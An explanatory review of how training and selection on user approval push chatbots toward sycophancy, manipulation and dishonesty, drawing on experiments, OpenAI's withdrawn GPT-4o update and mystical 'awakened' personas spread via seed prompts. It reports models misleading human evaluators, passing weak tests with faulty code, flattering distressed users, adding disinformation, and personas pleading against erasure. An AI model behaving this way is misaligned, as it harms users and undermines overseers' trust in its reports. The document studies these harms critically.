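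Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which is small for a commercial chatbot. The researchers got similar increases in harm with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion.

The conversations were short, since the model trained on only one or two of its own turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much beyond the level in the short conversations. The study therefore provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

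Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but few companies disclose what they train on, so there is no good comparison group.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart emojis used real users, who put a heart on only about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the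 versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one. The larger increase is much too large to be chance, but the smaller one is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 19 percent. That interval treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

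The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by about 4 and 16 percent. The heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users seldom reward them.

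The versions trained on hearts also said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the version with the highest weight says "bye" each time.

People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, when they are thanking the chatbot or leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, whether or not the farewell had caused the heart. Training then made farewells more common, including in conversations that the user hadn't meant to end.

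The extra farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, there were about 21,000 more "bye" messages per million replies. If these drew hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add about 21 hearts, out of an increase of 280. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone.

Saying goodbye too early and asking fewer questions closely fits what the hearts rewarded, but it makes people less likely to stay in conversation, so someone trying to keep users talking would be unlikely to design a chatbot that way. Meta had chosen hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay, but that correlation came from chatbots that hadn't been trained on hearts. Once training favoured whatever predicted a heart, the model could earn a higher score without giving users any more reason to return. The A/B test measured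 hearts, so it doesn't show what happened to return visits.

It is also unclear whether any of this was manipulative. A warm tone is different from taking a user's side in a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues found that warmth alone had no clear effect on how people rated advice. Hearts seem to reward warmth more than quality ratings do, so the choice of approval signal affects which behaviour spreads.

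Meta's result was far milder than the one in the simulations. Its users were real people, and most could not be gamed as the simulated users could. Its training also included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and it used hearts that people had given to earlier chatbots, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings for every version. Any of these differences could have limited the harm. Han and colleagues propose counting the heart score only when a reply is already very helpful, which should allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the user is leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

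### Human evaluators and a disputed result

Williams and colleagues cited a study with real people in support of their simulations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, small language models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the results, and gave them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

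After training, evaluators approved the programs 14 percentage points more often, and the answers 6 or 9 points more often depending on the reward model, but the share of programs and answers that were correct barely changed. Evaluators accepted wrong programs 48 percent of the time, up from 30 percent before training. They accepted wrong answers about stories 70 percent of the time, up from 47 percent, when the reward model was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. Evaluators made more mistakes overall, even though they spent at least as much time on the trained models' work.

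The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Models rewarded for being correct became more accurate and misled people much less, which suggests that the reward was the problem.

The results on the stories now look weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, so the chatbot could usually only guess. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

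Chandna and colleagues then retrained a newer model, giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but the original pattern didn't return, so that pattern may also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. They tested only one of the two reward models for the stories and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what evaluators see, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot couldn't read the full story.

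The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has retrained those models with the faults corrected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The reward also came from two easy automatic tests, which Wen and colleagues used in place of human judgement. The result is therefore evidence that weak checks can favour errors people miss, but only indirect evidence about training on approval. Micah Carroll worked on both the critique and the simulated-user experiment, and the critique doesn't dispute that training on user feedback can lead models to mislead people.

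### Later experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the four simulated settings with real users or with a model as large as the leading commercial ones. Later work has tested parts of the result.

Training also exploits unplanned features of a signal when the users are real. Cursor's coding model is another example, besides the broken commands. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. It began asking more questions, and its rate of editing started to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Training on users' reactions also improved the product. In A/B tests, users kept 2.3 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Selection on approval can therefore produce both useful and unwanted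 changes in the same model.

Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement over a much longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of improvement to social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement rising over nine months after launch. The models also broke their instructions 78 percent less often. Higher engagement doesn't show whether users were better or worse off. The paper lists detecting reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers didn't want) and training over several turns as unsolved problems. The question the ten-turn simulations left open is therefore still open in a system with millions of users.

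El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become dishonest when they compete for an audience. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten pairings of a model with a type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

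But approval and dishonesty didn't always rise together. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, although the audience preferred its new pitches only 50.1 percent of the time. Approval can hardly explain that increase, which may be a side effect of the training method. The other model's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The results support a link between audience approval and dishonesty in some markets, but they don't show that the audience was always rewarding dishonesty.

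There is some evidence that real users reward harmful agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded pairs of replies from three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 20 percent, a gap of about 9 points. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it, but the gap was 23 points when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the preference for the same kind of claim leaned slightly toward less agreeable replies.

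This makes it look unrealistic to assume that every user is gameable, but a minority still could be. An average across voters can't show how a small group would react, and Chatbot Arena's votes usually compare two different models, which may differ in more than agreement. In the same research, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. A chatbot with a memory may therefore adjust its agreement to the user before anyone trains it on that user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

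The experiments above show that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic or dishonest, but not that it did so in most existing models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. It tested whether the models abandoned correct answers when users objected, echoed users' opinions and flattered users who asked for advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4 percentage points.

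These models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies rather than from repeated training on their own users' reactions. The examples for supervised fine-tuning could also pass on the effects of earlier selection if they came from chatbots trained on approval. But that explanation is harder to argue for the increase in OLMo 3, which echoed users' opinions 82 percent of the time after preference training and 94 percent after a final stage that used no human approval and rewarded answers a program can check.

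## Choosing between model versions and competing products

A company can end up with a manipulative chatbot by building several versions and releasing the one that users like best, even if no single round of training makes the chatbot more manipulative. The versions will differ in ways that nobody planned, including how much they flatter. Suppose five candidates vary in flattery by chance, and flattery has a modest correlation of 0.3 with how often users return. The candidate with the best return rate will be, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more flattering than the typical one. If the company builds the next candidates from that one, the increases can add up.

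Choosing between versions can also favour effects that ratings of single replies don't capture. A thumbs-up reflects a user's immediate reaction to a reply, while return visits over several weeks also depend on how the version has affected users, such as by making them rely on it.

### Short-sighted learners in a population

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of effect in very simple programs. The paper concerns systems that change the people they serve. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. One way to discourage the second is to train the system only on its immediate reward, because the benefit of changing the readership comes later.

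The researchers tested that safeguard with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner averages −0.5 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Cooperation stands in for influencing users, because it gives up reward now to improve later conditions. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect every time.

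Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still trained only on the current round. Yet in large populations with frequent replacement, learners often cooperated more than they defected.

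This happened because a learner's score depends partly on what it did earlier. A cooperator that switches to defecting gains half a point once. From the next round on, it scores −0.5 while steady cooperators score 0, so it is likely to be replaced. No learner has to work out that cooperating earns a higher score over time. The same thing happened in a prediction task where a worse guess about one number made another number easier to predict later.

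Short-sighted training can also fail without a population. With a standard method called Q-learning, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. A learner's current choice usually matched its previous one, so Q-learning credited the current choice to cooperate with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. But this result required specially chosen starting conditions.

Another experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users visited more often if the site showed them articles they liked. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, either with no selection or with the most accurate ones replacing the least accurate every ten steps.

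In this simulation, users changed even without selection because the researchers had built that in. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the entire audience. Selection improved accuracy sooner, but it also made the audience narrow faster and users' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with more change when accuracy was above about 60 percent and less change when it was below that. The results also depended on the audience changing faster than individual users' interests. So selection can increase a system's influence on its users, but a system can also influence them without it.

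A/B tests of chatbots resemble these experiments in that each group of users stays with one version, so that version gets the credit for any lasting change in its users. In the game and the prediction task, Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner faced conditions another had created. A company could similarly rotate users between versions during a test, but it would then struggle to measure which version keeps users. Rotation also didn't help in the news simulation. The comparison has limits, since the effect in the game was strongest in large populations and an A/B test usually compares only a few chatbots.

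### How version HH won

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. OpenAI was then working on an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The planned changes included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI later concluded that the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

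Of the candidates A/B tested on users, one that staff called HH did clearly better than the rest. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

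OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. In both, the company gave more weight to the A/B results than to the testers' doubts.

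HH reached all users by Friday 25 April, and Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that HH validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

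The previous version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Choosing between whole versions often forces such compromises, because removing one trait while keeping the others takes more training. In Elliott Sober's terms, keeping GG was selection *of* a flattering model but selection *for* its technical skills.

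The evidence of selection on approval is stronger for HH. OpenAI's teams reviewed how they had trained it and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. After this training, users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to return daily. However, neither account compares HH with an otherwise identical version trained without the new signal. Users may also have preferred HH partly for its better memory or more recent information.

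### What OpenAI intended, foresaw and missed

OpenAI intended people to like ChatGPT and return to it. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot, though some staff thought this tracking was irrelevant. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". Neither account shows that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users. The company's Model Spec discouraged flattery, and OpenAI withdrew HH even though HH had raised the numbers the company was tracking.

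OpenAI foresaw the general risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying how chatbots mirror users and how users rely on them emotionally. Employees had argued about emotional manipulation as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology and some Replika customers said they needed their chatbots in order to manage depression. The testers' doubts about HH were a more specific warning.

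OpenAI missed how far the behaviour had gone and how much it mattered. The results of its automatic behaviour tests looked good, and its A/B tests didn't measure sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A separate team of investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for users in distress. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Even if the flattery was unplanned, OpenAI was negligent not to have a test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI could have done the same.

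OpenAI kept GG for its coding, which suggests that the company tolerated the model's flattery rather than relied on it. The company's response to complaints about GPT-5, which flattered people less, is harder to classify.

### From GPT-5 to the end of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, made after the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

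Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that people can form powerful attachments to a chatbot without having any delusions. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. In mid-October, Altman said that the company had dealt with the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a target of increasing daily users by 5 percent.

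OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o flattered people when it restored the model because customers missed it. Restoring it was closer to relying on flattery than keeping GG for its coding was. But customers said they missed GPT-4o's warmth, conversational style and help with creative work, all of which a chatbot can offer without telling people they are right. The decision shows that OpenAI accepted a known risk to keep users, but not that it wanted the flattery.

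OpenAI (2026) justified GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT by citing its tiny share of daily users. That share understates the model's appeal because only paying subscribers could use it, and they had to select it manually. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described some users' attempts to recreate it. Developers could still use the original, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

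OpenAI wrote that feedback from the people who had wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and mentioned changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A small group of strongly attached users therefore helped determine how the default models behaved for everyone else.

The controls let OpenAI make the default version less effusive without losing customers who want more warmth. But the people most susceptible to flattery may be the ones who turn the warmth up. As with the gameable users in the simulations, average flattery could fall while a minority gets more of it.

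After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its later publications show some of these changes. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The new model did slightly worse than the previous one on emotional reliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also checked for such problems while trying the model on real users, and saw no increase. Neither account of HH suggests that its A/B test included such a check.

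However, emotional reliance is different from sycophancy, and the card's safety chapter gives no separate score for sycophancy. The headings on safety, health and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover mental health and deceiving users, but they don't mention sycophancy either. OpenAI evidently has a measure of sycophancy, since GPT-4o scored highest of its models. It may run that test before every launch without publishing the result. But outsiders can't tell from these documents how sycophantic the new models are, or how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

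### Selecting replies for engagement

Makers of companion chatbots, which exist mainly for company and entertainment, have selected for engagement more openly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described how this worked at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company had trained its chatbot on novels, and the new method didn't retrain it. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, a small reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

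The reward model learned from past conversations to predict what users would do next. In one version, it predicted whether the user would keep talking. In another, it predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. A third version combined the two. The researchers compared each with the same chatbot without selection, using groups of new users over 30 days:

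| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The figures for users who stayed have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative increases, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 30 percent increase could mean going from 10 percent of users to 13 percent.

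The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a company that judged its chatbot only by conversation length would have chosen a different version from one that judged it by return visits. Selecting replies likely to get the top star rating had no clear effect on conversation length, probably because users gave that rating to 84 percent of the replies they rated.

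Chai's experiment shows that selection can raise engagement a great deal without any change to the chatbot itself, but it doesn't show how the selected replies did this. They may have contained better stories or more flattery, or made it awkward to leave, as some companion apps' farewell messages do. Irvine and colleagues didn't analyse the replies' content or whether users were better off. Engagement also depends on more than content, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

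More use may not mean more benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so this finding doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone. But it means a company can't take frequent return visits as proof that a version is good for its users.

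### Testing variants on public leaderboards

Companies also compare their models on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which scores each model based on visitors' votes. A high ranking brings publicity, so companies have a reason to release whichever version voters like.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

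Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the winner is partly the version that got lucky with its voters. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Their simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

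Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The test with identical copies is still convincing, since any difference between the copies' scores had to come from chance.

The study is about inflated scores and didn't measure flattery. Selection of this kind is also weaker than it looks, because a version can win by luck without having any trait that voters prefer. But if versions differ in how agreeable they are, the votes could favour the more agreeable ones, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' findings on Arena voters suggest. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the winning private versions were more sycophantic than the losing ones.

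Training can also fit a model to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A model trained this way may not reach ordinary users, since the site doesn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard is the one the company sells.

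### Competing for an audience

Companies that use chatbots to win customers or votes add another layer of selection. El and Zou imitated this in their experiment with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, where the audience consisted of 20 simulated people with short biographies. In a variant called text feedback, each model learned to predict these people's comments as well as to write the kind of text they preferred. The summary of the paper gives large relative increases in harm, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, but most of the underlying rates are low. The table shows them before and after training with text feedback:

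| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% to 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% to 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+39.8%) |
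| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Each test covered 1,024 products, candidates or news articles. For the Qwen model, the 188.6 percent increase meant going from about 17 posts with disinformation to about 49. The 14 percent increase in misleading sales pitches meant about three more.

The summary also makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from two different models. The 4.9 percent gain in votes comes from the Llama model, and the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation comes from the Qwen model, whose own gain in votes in that training run was 2.4 percent. The vote gains are percentage points above an even split, so 4.9 means the audience preferred the trained model's messages 54.9 percent of the time.

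Some of the recorded harm is unlikely to have won approval. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news article said at least 78. Readers are unlikely to prefer a post because of that difference, so the error looks more like a side effect of training. Selection more plausibly explains a sales pitch that invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" for a watch case, since the detail makes the product more attractive.

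El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographics such as age, sex, education and income. The trained models again became more popular, but the harms were less consistent. Populist rhetoric rose in every run, and misleading sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent. The effect of competition therefore depends on what the audience rewards and what it can check. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented facts.

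The paper describes the danger as a race to the bottom, in which each competitor has to match the others' dishonesty. Such a race would require rivals to respond to one another over many rounds, but the experiment trained each model once and compared it with the version before training. The results therefore support only the first step of the race, and only for some kinds of message.

### Pressure against flattery

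Customers can also push companies away from flattery. Public complaints got HH withdrawn within days, even though it had won its A/B test. People in the test had judged only their own conversations. Once everyone had HH, users could compare its replies and see that it praised almost anything. This pressure works best on flattery that is easy to recognise and ridicule, and a reply that quietly takes a user's side in a quarrel is unlikely to be mocked online.

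Complaints don't always lead to more honest models, either. After GPT-5 came out, they helped bring back a more sycophantic one. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still object to flattery, although the reviewer's own five tests "told a different story". Companies hear most from people with strong feelings, and those people disagree about what they want.

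Lawsuits can make the worst outcomes expensive for developers. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to a Japanese record, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

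Regulators have begun to ask how OpenAI chooses its models. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Such demands could change how companies make these choices, because testers' written doubts about a version can become evidence. Managers then have a reason to act on those doubts, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.

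Legal pressure is a slow check on selection, since a case can take years and a company may release several new models in that time. It also concentrates on deaths and severe breakdowns. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot endorses their side of a quarrel will probably never sue. Even severe cases are difficult to attribute to a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It is hard to know how many would have had a crisis anyway, and harder still to prove in court that flattery caused it.

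Business customers have a reason to want accurate answers, because a firm that acts on bad advice is harmed by it. They can also test a model on their own work before buying. This should favour honesty where mistakes are easy to see, as in code that has to run. The effect should be weaker for advice on strategy or management, where managers may enjoy agreement like anyone else and results can take years to appear. Demand for technical skill can also protect a flattering model, as it did when OpenAI kept GG. Business customers would reduce flattery only if they tested for it directly and were willing to reject a model that codes well but fails the test.

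## Chatbot personas that spread from user to user

Selection can also act on text that people copy from one chatbot to another, including prompts that give a chatbot a persona, meaning a character it maintains across replies. The best-documented example is a group of mystical personas that appeared in 2025.

### What Adele Lopez found

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described Reddit users who believed their chatbot had "awakened" as a self-aware being. The chatbots wrote at length about spirals, recursion and the pain of losing their memory when a chat ended. Lopez traced almost all the cases to ChatGPT, and probably to its GPT-4o model.

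The cases tended to follow a similar course. In April 2025 a user would report the awakening, and in May introduce the persona on Reddit with a long statement written by the chatbot. The user then gradually stopped posting about earlier interests. Often the user and the persona then began a project. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others saved "spores", collections of text that describe one persona well enough to restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing but chatbot text, and users pasted replies back and forth so that two personas could converse.

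Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the same kind, so the text can set off the behaviour in a new chat. But CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote in March 2026, reports that the personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o produced the same themes without a seed.

The surge began at the start of April 2025, about three weeks before the sycophantic version HH reached all users. Lopez therefore suspects the update of 27 March. Users also credited ChatGPT's new memory of past chats, which OpenAI didn't launch until 10 April, after the surge had started.

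### What the cases can't show

Lopez found the cases by reading through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In a reply to a reader, Lopez mentioned recording 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reported a later estimate of about 10,000 cases across several sites. Neither estimate comes from a sample of chatbot users, so nobody knows how common the personas were.

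The method also overrepresents personas that spread, because someone who talks to a mystical chatbot in private leaves nothing on Reddit to find. According to CivAI, about 30 percent of the cases went on to a project, but these were people who had already posted in public, so the share among everyone who met such a persona could be far lower. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but he had no comparison group of other Reddit users.

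Harm is even harder to judge from posts. Lopez thought most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but also reported harmless cases. The reported outcomes ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. Lopez wrote little in the report about what the false beliefs were. When a reader objected, Lopez replied that describing them might expose individuals to hostility and that many cases were borderline.

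*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on private conversations. Belief in AI sentience recurs in its case summaries, often alongside rituals or supposed supernatural powers, so these themes are more than a style of public posting. But a study of people in delusional spirals can't show how often other users encounter the same material.

### The pattern and the persona

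Lopez treated the persona as the agent in these cases and the language model as the material it runs on. In his essay *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator, meaning the thing whose copies inherit its features, is a pattern of information that can exist in both chatbots and people, rather than the persona. He sees the persona as only a symptom of that pattern, like a cough that may help a virus spread.

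A persona's text can spread for reasons unrelated to what the persona seems to intend. Suppose a persona writes that it is afraid of being erased and asks the user to save a description of it. If people repost such pleas more often than cheerful greetings, the pleas will become more common, whether the fear is real, imitated or meaningless. A persona could therefore be sincere, in whatever sense a chatbot can be, while the pattern behind it spreads by taking up people's time and encouraging false beliefs. Douglas concludes that a kind persona is no evidence that the pattern is harmless.

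### Four routes and the harm each should favour

Biologists call the harm a parasite does to its host virulence. A parasite that takes more from its host may multiply faster, but it gains nothing if the host dies before passing it on. How much harm pays off depends on how the parasite travels. Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm |
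|---|---|---|
| Lasting relationship | Keeps returning for weeks or months | Low, because a user in hospital stops chatting |
| Public posting | Stays well enough to post and persuade others | Higher, though a breakdown can either put readers off or attract attention |
| Training data | Uploads the text once | Potentially the highest, because the user's later health makes no difference |
| Model to model | Nothing, once models exchange text directly | Unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

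The argument identifies routes by which a persona can spread even if it harms users, but it doesn't show that harm helps it spread. A manifesto from a healthy user can enter training data as easily as one from a user in crisis. Selection would favour harmful personas only if they produced more copies than harmless ones, perhaps because sleepless, isolated people write more. A lasting relationship with one user also fits the argument poorly, because the persona persists without reproducing.

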